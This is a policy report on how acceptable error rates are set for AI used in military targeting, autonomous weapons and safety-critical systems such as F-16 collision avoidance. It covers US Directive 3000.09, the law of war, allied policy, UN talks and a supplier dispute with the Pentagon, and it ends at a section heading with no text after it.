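# Setting acceptable error rates for AI in lethal and safety-critical military decisions

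## The decisions, the errors and the people who set the limits

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor feeds for targets, rank those targets for attack, steer some weapons onto them, and run equipment whose failure can kill the people who depend on it. Every such system is sometimes wrong. Recognition software, for example, will sometimes label a civilian lorry as a military one or miss a missile launcher. A force that fields the software therefore accepts some rate of error, even if nobody has written the figure down. Setting an acceptable error rate means stating in writing how often the system may be wrong at a particular task in a particular setting, giving a reason for the figure, and having testers check it.

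No armed force wants to avoid wrongful attacks by never firing, so the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, and the term includes unacceptable collateral damage.

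### Three kinds of use

How much error is tolerable depends on how the system's output is used. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. Error limits also need to be tied to a particular system, because a rate that would be harmless in a list that analysts have time to check could be reckless in a missile.

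A decision-support system nominates, ranks or describes targets or courses of action, and a person decides. The best-known US example is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, generates ranked target lists, and proposes which unit should strike and with which munition, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US regional command uses it. The attraction is speed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an Army corps with Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the US campaign against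 Iran that began in February 2026.

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said during that campaign that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". By his account, an error in a Maven list can lead to a strike only if a person approves the target. But Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough when AI shortens the time left to intervene.

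A weapon that selects and engages its own targets has no such step. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* classes it as arguably autonomous under the US definition. Such weapons look for a pre-programmed radio signature. If a civilian radar matched the signature closely enough, nobody would be there to notice the mistake.

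Such weapons already exist. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites a survey that found 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets without human intervention, and another 50 recognised targets for an operator, who then decided whether to attack. Those that could attack without intervention were mainly defences against incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. They generally followed simple written rules, attacked objects rather than people, and worked at sea or around bases, where few civilians were likely to be nearby.

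In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering drone that can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. Analysts disagree about how autonomous it is. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, holds that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy on board, though Russia has come closest with the V2U.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as safety-critical if its failure would cause death, damage to property or other unacceptable harm. Weapons also fit that definition, so the term is more useful here for functions that protect people, such as missile warning and collision avoidance. One example is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, fitted to F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain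 map. If a crash is close, it warns the pilot, and if the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and then returns control.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The jet's automatic recovery system saved it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that this system contains no machine learning (software that takes its behaviour from training data instead of written rules). It is therefore more useful as an example of how to set limits than of how neural networks fail, because its engineers had to decide in advance which errors they would rather have.

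### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

US policy classifies weapons by the operator's role. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, but it can still track potential targets, alert the operator to them, time the shot and home in on the target. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that can engage without the operator's approval, but the operator can step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

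These are American definitions, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on one. Even under the American definitions, a weapon's category can depend on how a unit chooses to operate it. Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", meaning one who supervises and can interrupt. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in practice. The drone could become an autonomous weapon without any change to its recognition software, which would then make the same mistakes without an operator having to approve each target first.

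The term "specific target group" is also ambiguous. The directive gives a particular tank formation or flotilla as examples and excludes a general type, such as one model of tank. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is hard to say whether an operator or the software selected those targets. The answer matters for error rates because recognizing one group on an empty plain is easier than recognizing single vehicles in a district with traffic.

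CSIS wants to change the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that can select targets and direct other weapons onto them without needing an operator. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year, so the definitions above, which date from January 2023, may change.

### False alarms, misses and failures that are neither

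A hypothetical drone carries a camera and recognition software that classifies the vehicles below it as military or civilian. The software gives each vehicle a confidence score and nominates those that score high enough as targets.

A targeting system raises a false alarm if it labels a bus as a target, and it commits a miss if it passes over a rocket launcher. The false-alarm rate is the share of things that are not lawful targets which the system labels as targets, and the miss rate is the share of real targets or threats which it fails to label. The two errors endanger different people, the bus passengers in a false alarm and the soldiers within range of the launcher in a miss. The balance is different in a missile-warning system, where a miss can kill the crew, while a false alarm uses up some decoy flares and makes the crew a little less likely to believe the next warning.

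A single "accuracy" figure hides all this, and so does an error count without a denominator. *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article by Shapiro, describes how Colonel Pete Mapes reviewed the stalled collision-avoidance programme in 2003 and found that the study he had received had no denominators. The pattern of pilot deaths became clear enough to justify the system only after he obtained the flying hours.

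The engineers of that system ranked its errors openly by setting three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) describes a false alarm, or "nuisance" activation, as an unnecessary or untimely intervention that disrupts the pilot and damages trust. A fighter pilot on a low-level attack run has good reason to fear an autopilot that takes the controls, so the designers made the system act only later than a human pilot would.

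Testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since 2014. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind. By using it, the Air Force has accepted that it will miss the other 2 percent, probably in part to limit nuisance activations.

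Outdated intelligence can cause a failure that is neither a false alarm nor a miss by the software. On 28 February 2026 a US cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed over 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps had not been updated to show that the building, once part of a military base, was now in civilian use. It also found that the building had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and it remains unclear whether AI played a role.

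Even if AI played no role in the strike, the case matters for setting error limits, because recognition software could have identified the building's outline perfectly and the missile would still have hit a school. The Pentagon's definition of failure covers this because it includes human error and faulty human-machine interaction as well as malfunctions, jamming and decoys. An error limit for the recognition software alone is much narrower. Whoever sets a limit has to say whether it applies to the software or to the whole chain from sensor to strike, which is what civilians on the ground would care about.

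### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how often a system performs as required under stated conditions. Predictability is how well someone can foresee its behaviour in a particular circumstance. If the invented drone software sorts vehicles correctly at a steady, high rate through a summer of trials, it is reliable in summer, on that range, with those vehicles. But an operator can't tell from those trials whether the software will be right about the lorry now on the screen, half under a tarpaulin at dusk.

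The ICRC also distinguishes between predictability in the narrow sense, which is knowing the process by which a system works, and in the broad sense, which is knowing what outcome will follow. A rule-based air-defence gun is predictable in the narrow sense because an engineer can read its rules. Like all autonomous weapons, it is still partly unpredictable in the broad sense, because something in the environment triggers the attack and the user does not know beforehand exactly what, when or where. Machine learning removes much of the narrow predictability too, since users often cannot trace how the software reached its output. Commanders can regain some predictability by restricting the weapon's task, the area in which it operates and the time for which it is active.

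An error rate measures reliability averaged over circumstances, so an authority that looks only at the rate will treat two systems as equals even if one is much more dangerous. For example, a commander can ground a system in fog if it is known to fail only then, but won't know when to ground one that fails just as often for reasons nobody understands.

### The error limit and the decision threshold

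The error limit is the highest error rate that an authority will accept for a stated system, task and setting. The decision threshold is the confidence score above which the system nominates or engages a target. The two are easy to confuse, and the US directive adds to the confusion by using the phrase "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for what are limits under these definitions.

The threshold is a setting inside the machine. If a technician raises it, the drone software nominates fewer vehicles, so false alarms fall and misses rise, but the software gets no better at telling a bus from a troop carrier. In the F-16 system, the equivalent setting determines when the autopilot takes over.

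The limit is a judgement about what is tolerable, so it cannot be determined by adjusting the software. It stays the same when conditions change, but the error rate at a fixed threshold does not. A threshold that screens out nearly every civilian vehicle in open desert may let many more through in a town full of pickup trucks. A unit that moves from the desert to the town without changing any settings can go from within its limit to well over it.

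### Who shares the decision

No single person sets the limit, tests the system against it and then uses the system. In the United States, the Department of Defense spreads the work across its offices and the military services, with industry alongside:

- The requirements authority, usually a military service whose requests the Joint Staff assesses, decides what the system must do and how well.
- Safety engineers decide which hazards need a change in the design and which remain as risks for someone to accept.
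- Testers decide whether the evidence bears out the claimed performance, first during development and then with typical users in realistic conditions.
- Lawyers decide whether the weapon, as its buyers intend to use it, is consistent with the law of war and other applicable law.
- Senior officials decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter development and, later, whether it may enter service, though some defensive and non-lethal types skip this review.
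- The commander decides whether to use the system in this place, against these targets, under these restrictions.
- The supplier decides how to build and train the software, and what it is willing to sell.

Unlike the others in this group, the supplier is outside the chain of command, but it has a large influence on the error rate. When a company retrains its model, the false-alarm and miss rates can both change even if nobody in the military has changed a setting. Suppliers can also refuse certain work. The AI company Anthropic, whose Claude model had been part of Maven since late 2024, would not work on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The government barred it from serving the US military, and other companies, including OpenAI, took over its role.

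The June 2026 memorandum addresses this problem through contracts. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it bars vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval and keeps commanders at every level personally accountable for its obligations. This places responsibility on the people who act last, but the supplier's training data and the engineers' choice of threshold have already done much to determine how often a system will be wrong before a commander takes charge of it.

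## What weapons policy requires

The main US rulebook for weapons that can select or engage targets by themselves is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter first issued it in 2012, and the department last revised it in January 2023. It sets out who must approve such weapons and what those officials must check first. It does not ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, although news reports often describe it as a ban. It also does not specify how often a weapon may hit the wrong target.

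### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes anything that isn't a weapon system, so it probably doesn't cover targeting software such as Maven. This is a large gap, since a faulty target list can kill as many people as a faulty drone. CSIS proposes a wider definition of an autonomous weapon that would close it. The House Armed Services Committee wants to close part of it through the 2027 defence bill, by having the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big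 change".

An autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless it belongs to an exempt group. The exemptions are:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select only materiel (equipment, not people);
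- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

The second group describes the missile-defence guns that navies have used for decades. An incoming missile leaves little time for deliberation, and few other things in the sky look like one.

The first exemption is harder to defend. If an operator must approve each vehicle before the invented drone attacks it, the drone is semi-autonomous and no senior official has to review it. If the same drone can also attack on its own, even in a mode the unit seldom uses, it needs both approvals. As with the Altius, the software is no better in one mode than in the other. The exemption makes sense only if the operator catches a good part of the software's mistakes, and the directive doesn't require anyone to measure this.

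Exempt weapons must still be tested, and officials must document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, ideally before development and again before fielding. Without senior approval, commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. Department policy would therefore bar a unit from deciding in the field to let the drone choose its own targets.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. The list is sensible because each item can change the error rate. But the directive gives no measure of "substantially", so after a supplier retrains a recognition model, someone has to judge whether the change is large enough to require a new review.

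### What the reviewers check

Three officials must agree before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group advises the officials, with members from their offices and from the department's lawyers, testers and AI office. Fielding means any operational use, so a service can't avoid the second review by calling its weapon a prototype.

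The first review is mainly about design and plans. The officials must verify that:

- the design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment;
- the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area that they intended, and will otherwise stop or ask the operator for more input;
- the way it selects targets, together with the way the force means to use it, accounts for risks to non-targets;
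- its safety and security features minimise the probability and consequences of failures;
- the test plans are demanding enough, given what a mistake could do;
- any AI in the weapon will follow the department's ethical principles;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

By the second review, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. The developers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears later. Operators need adequate training and an interface they can readily understand, and the lawyers must have finished their review.

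The officials must also confirm that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. This may be the most useful item on either list for error limits. Monitoring could reveal that the invented drone raises more false alarms in a town, which a test report from the desert won't show. It is less clear what the monitors should do next, because the directive gives no error rate at which a unit must stop using the weapon.

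If there is an urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers only the approvals and the checks that go with them. The directive's section on testing has no waiver clause, so a weapon exempted from the review should still be tested. The Congressional Research Service says the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

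The public sees almost none of this. In September 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. Congress sees more because the department must send it a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. But the public has no way to know whether reviewers have ever accepted a definite error rate for a particular weapon.

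### "Acceptable levels" without a figure

The directive repeatedly calls for minimising the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", rather than to the lowest level possible.

This definition is reasonable, but the directive does not specify what level is acceptable or how reviewers should determine it. The definition of an unintended engagement includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage" beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Someone must therefore decide both what damage is unacceptable and how often it can be tolerated. Because rules of engagement differ between campaigns, the same strike could count as an unintended engagement in one and an intended one in another, so two commands could keep honest records of the same weapon and report different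 error rates.

The directive requires testers to assess a weapon's reliability to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement or of interference by outsiders. A drone with a large warhead, meant for use in a district with traffic, should therefore face a harder test than a small interceptor over open sea, but the people running the programme decide how much harder.

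The nearest thing to an error limit is the requirement that the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous functions in weapons. Although they are called minimums, these thresholds would be error limits. The directive lists this duty among research and development priorities, next to new methods of testing, which suggests that its drafters thought researchers still had to work out the thresholds. The next paragraph makes the same official responsible for formulating "concrete, testable requirements", but only for the parts of a weapon that are not AI. For the AI parts, the equivalent job is to turn the department's ethical principles into testable requirements. One of those principles is that AI should be reliable within "explicit, well-defined uses".

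No thresholds of this kind appear to be public. The directive doesn't require the department to publish them, so they may exist in restricted documents, or the work may never have been finished. Figures for individual weapons are more likely to be in each programme's requirements, where the services record key performance parameters that the Joint Staff then assesses. More information may come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), which gave intelligence and defence officials until early October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. But the memorandum provides for publication only "where appropriate", and a standard testing method would not itself set an acceptable error rate.

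A single error limit for all weapons would be a mistake, because no number could be both loose enough for a last-ditch missile defence and strict enough for a drone over a market. But that doesn't justify letting reviewers approve a weapon without recording a limit for it. With a recorded limit, later testers could show that the weapon had failed to meet it. Under the current text, a programme whose weapon turns out worse than expected can always claim that the new error rate is acceptable too.

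### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon's design leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this refers to broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, including a decision that the use is lawful and careful enough. It does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander who studied the test results, chose an empty stretch of coast, set a time limit and launched an autonomous weapon might satisfy the requirement without seeing a target.

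US officials deliberately made the term flexible. In a white paper of August 2018, the government argued that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment", because what is appropriate differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The US mission to the United Nations had taken the same position in 2016, according to Just Security. The reasoning is sound, though limited. A sailor who had to approve every shot against a salvo of missiles would probably be too slow to save the ship, while an operator watching a parked lorry may have ten minutes to look again.

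The drawback is that nobody can fail the requirement, because the directive doesn't set a level of judgment that a weapon must allow. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the requirement "has lacked a clear definition", and Just Security likewise finds no formal or agreed one. A tester can check the requirements around it, such as whether trained operators understand the display and can switch the weapon off, but has no standard for finding that a weapon allowed too little judgment. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) grants that the Pentagon is serious about having a process, but calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns that these weapons raise.

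Officials have sometimes described the rule as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and cited the directive (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That phrase usually means that a person selects each target or target group, but the directive includes a procedure for approving weapons that work without such a person. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so. The official may therefore have been describing current practice, which is easier to change than a rule.

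Human judgment also can't replace an error limit, because good judgment depends on knowing the error rate. A commander deciding whether to send the hypothetical drone over a town needs to know how often it mistakes buses for troop carriers in towns. The directive nearly requires this when it calls for training that lets commanders understand the "capabilities, and limitations" of a weapon's autonomy. The most direct way to comply would be to give commanders a false-alarm rate measured for the setting where the weapon will be used.

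The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the phrase more concrete in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene or end an engagement, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. It would also require monitoring data for the people in control and a record of the data and logic behind each target selection. An inspector can check for most of these. However, according to NOTUS, the text does not detail what the human judgment itself would look like.

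The same draft would write the directive's review process into law and set up a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository may do more for error limits than any refinement of the term "appropriate". Tests measure error rates only under test-range conditions. A repository would begin to show the rates elsewhere, provided that someone also counts the engagements that went well.

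### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The Pentagon's 90 days to update the directive ended on 3 September 2026. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and no reissued text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available. The law requires the department to notify the defence committees in Congress of a change within 30 days, so they may learn of one before the public does.

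A revised directive could be stricter or looser than the current one. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. If the Pentagon wrote that definition into the directive and set the level as a number, the requirement would be stricter than any the directive contains now.

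Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, expects the opposite. In a letter of 12 June to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to US troops. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and his questions covered targeting recommendations as well as weapons. He also raised the danger that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause a bad incident, since a single one could lead a host country to withdraw US basing or overflight rights. Error rates from ordinary trials would miss this danger, because the adversary would choose inputs that the software gets wrong.

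Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 text as a Pentagon official, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys, and that the current directive was meant to adapt to new technology. Soldiers have strong reasons to dislike weapons that might attack them, but weaker ones when the likely victims are civilians in another country. Even Horowitz would like Congress to write the human role in decisions to use force into law.

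### Other governments and the UN talks

Allied policy is similar in that it describes the human role in flexible terms and sets no general error rate. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepted that this could mean supervising the weapon live or only setting its operating limits in advance. *JSP 936*, the ministry's 2024 rulebook on dependable AI, turns the policy into duties for staff and requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. It makes clearer who is answerable than the American directive does, and it covers AI across defence, whereas the directive covers only weapons.

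In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. Under its reliability principle, which closely resembles the Pentagon's, AI should have well-defined uses, and its users should test it within those uses throughout its life. A member state could meet this principle with almost any error rate, as long as it had measured the rate.

Campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. "Control" suggests a closer link between a person and each attack than "judgment" does, but Just Security considers it equally ambiguous. How much control is meaningful depends on the weapon and the setting, as does the level of judgment required under the American policy.

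China has told the UN talks that it opposes unacceptable autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Its papers list traits such as having no human intervention at any stage, being impossible to stop once started, and being able to evolve beyond what people expect. A weapon with a working off switch would fall outside that definition, no matter how often it hit the wrong target. Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is enough and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

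Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. An expert group took over in 2017. Its 2025 draft text combined the rival phrases into "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also listed practical measures, including limits on the types of target, how long a weapon operates and the area it covers. Such limits can reduce wrongful attacks even without agreement on an acceptable error rate, because a weapon that searches a small area for an hour encounters fewer buses than one that roams for a day.

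The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, without prejudging its legal form, and to report to the convention's review conference in 2026. That November, governments decided to begin developing international rules. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules, and because the convention works by consensus, a few objecting states can block agreement. This process is very unlikely to produce a shared numerical error limit, but a duty on each state to test its weapons and restrict where they operate seems achievable.

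### Whether a supplier can set its own limit

In early 2026 Anthropic, an AI supplier, tried to impose a limit that the government had not set. In January Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association read the order as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Anthropic's contract contained safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The company refused to remove them, and in February and March the Pentagon took what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it.

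In a statement of 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, but he did not say how reliable they would need to be. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and wrote that they may prove critical to national defence. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

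The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it would not let a company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. The two sides disagreed about who gets to decide whether to field such weapons, and whether that decision should be in a contract or in a policy that the department can rewrite. They did not openly disagree about whether to field them now.

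The June memorandum gives the government's case more fully. The White House blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and wants troops to be confident that their tools will be available when needed. The memorandum bars vendors from disabling or altering, without approval, systems that troops rely on. It also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, even where those companies are only subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for testing and other purposes.

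A company that could switch off a targeting system mid-campaign because it disapproved of how an army was using it would hold a power that voters never gave it. The ban on unapproved changes also helps maintain error limits, since unannounced retraining can invalidate months of testing. But "lawful" is a weak standard for reliability. The senior review in Directive 3000.09 is department policy, which the deputy secretary can waive and the department can rewrite, so a use could become permissible without the software becoming more reliable.

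The supplier also has information that the reviewers need, because it has usually seen more of its model's failures than any customer has. It is therefore well placed to state the conditions in which it has tested the model and the error rates it found, and the memorandum does not prevent a contract from requiring such a statement. But the supplier knows far less about the targets, the terrain and the rules of engagement, so it is a poor judge of what error rate is tolerable in a given operation. A supplier that thinks the rate too high for a particular use can still decline the work, as Anthropic did, but after June 2026 it risks losing its other government contracts.

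## Choosing a benchmark: the law of war, human performance or no number

If a supplier is a poor judge of what error rate an operation can tolerate, whoever does judge it needs a benchmark. Military lawyers look to the law of war. Many officers and engineers would compare the rate with how often soldiers make the same mistake. Others want an international forum to set risk thresholds. Some critics hold that no error rate could be low enough to let a machine select its own targets.

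To apply these benchmarks to the hypothetical drone, suppose that in trials on a desert range its software labelled 2 percent of civilian vehicles as military (its false-alarm rate) and missed 10 percent of military ones. Suppose also that nobody has yet tested it in a town.

### What the law of war requires of an attacker

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined it, but most of its rules on attacks also bind non-members as customary law. Four of them bear on error rates:

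- Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
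- Attackers must take feasible precautions. They must do what is practically possible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.
- If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume that he or she is. The treaty has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as buses, though experts disagree about whether customary law includes it.

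None of these rules contains a percentage. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) found no legal threshold for how accurately a weapon must tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Their report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, drew on governments' submissions to the UN talks and a workshop with 27 legal experts.

The law of war judges each attack by what the attacker knew and expected beforehand, whereas an error rate describes the results of many attacks. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, give the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths and unpredictably causes fifteen. That attacker hasn't broken the proportionality rule as long as five deaths would not have been excessive. "Excessive" has no agreed definition, and the value of a target changes. For example, a tank firing on friendly troops is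 worth more as a target than the same tank far behind the lines.

An error rate still matters legally because a commander can use it to estimate how many mistakes to expect. Suppose a commander sends the drone over a town with 1,000 civilian vehicles and lets it attack on its own. Even if the false-alarm rate stayed at 2 percent, the software would mistake about 20 of those vehicles for targets. If the same drone attacks a tank formation on an empty plain, the expected number is zero because there are no civilian vehicles there. Only the attack on the plain is easy to defend in law, even though the software is equally accurate in both places.

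### The reasonable attacker

Schmitt and Thurnher, who are military lawyers, propose as a rule of thumb that an autonomous weapon should hold its fire if a reasonable attacker with the same information would do so because of the uncertainty. Some doubt is acceptable, and more is acceptable on an active battlefield than in a quiet area. They suggest that software could turn sensor readings into a probability that the target is lawful, and that people could set the level of doubt at which the weapon refrains from attacking, which this report calls a decision threshold.

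They even put a number on proportionality, writing that during intense fighting it would generally be reasonable to value an enemy tank at one civilian life. But this limits harm to bystanders in a single attack, and doesn't determine how often the software may mistake a bus for a tank.

The commander remains responsible for the decision to launch. To decide reasonably, he or she has to know how accurate the weapon is, what values its programmers built in, and whether those values suit the place. The decision becomes harder to justify the longer it has been since the last update, because civilians change their routines and the weapon may have outdated information about the area.

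One objection is that "reasonable" can fit almost any error rate. One commander might accept 2 percent and another insist on 0.2 percent, and an outsider would struggle to show that either had broken the law. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that proportionality has always left commanders a fairly broad margin of judgment, and that the law doesn't demand perfection from people or machines. The standard still limits commanders, since one who launched the drone over a town without asking for its false-alarm rate there would have trouble calling the decision reasonable. But testers can't use the standard to pass or fail a system.

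The duty to take precautions gives a firmer benchmark. Schmitt and Thurnher read it as barring a commander from using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less collateral damage, would be as likely to succeed and would not put its operator at significant risk. So the commander should require an operator's approval if there is time to get it and it would spare most of those 20 vehicles. Because the weapon is compared with the best feasible alternative, the highest lawful error rate falls as the alternatives improve.

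### What a legal weapons review can examine

States that have joined Additional Protocol I must check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has done such reviews since 1974 as a matter of policy. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that this legal review is separate from the senior review under Directive 3000.09 and from testing, although all three rely on the same evidence.

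A legal reviewer considers the warhead's effects, how the weapon delivers it, whether the weapon can be aimed at a specific target, and how the force intends to use it. For the drone, a careful reviewer would ask for the false-alarm rate in each intended setting and a list of the civilian vehicles that the software most often misidentifies. The review can't establish whether a particular attack next year will be proportionate, because nobody yet knows the target or who will be near it.

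A weapon can perform badly and still be lawful. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, a weapon is unlawful in itself only if there are no circumstances in which a force could use it as intended without indiscriminate effects. Iraq's Scud missiles were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities in 1991, but they were lawful against troops in open desert. Even a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers at all could be lawful in itself, as long as its users can keep it away from civilians.

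The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets a stricter test in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. An autonomous weapon must be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances, and reviewers must be able to understand, predict and explain what it does. If the drone's makers intended it for both desert and town, it might pass Schmitt and Thurnher's test, with only its use in the town judged unlawful, but it would probably fail the ICRC's test until its makers stopped intending it for use in the town.

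A force must be able to direct a weapon at a "specific military objective", but lawyers also disagree about what that means. Some of the experts whom Bruun and colleagues consulted thought that it could mean a class of objects, such as tanks, while others thought that it had to be one identified target. Under the second reading, sending the drone to look for any military vehicle in an area could be illegal even with a false-alarm rate of zero.

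Retraining also complicates weapons reviews. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets, but Wood and Hamilton warn that testing a model can take longer than building its successor. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development. This would probably catch problems earlier, but an independent reviewer would still have to check the final version, because the companies would decide when to consult the advisers and the advisers could not stop a product.

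### Matching human performance

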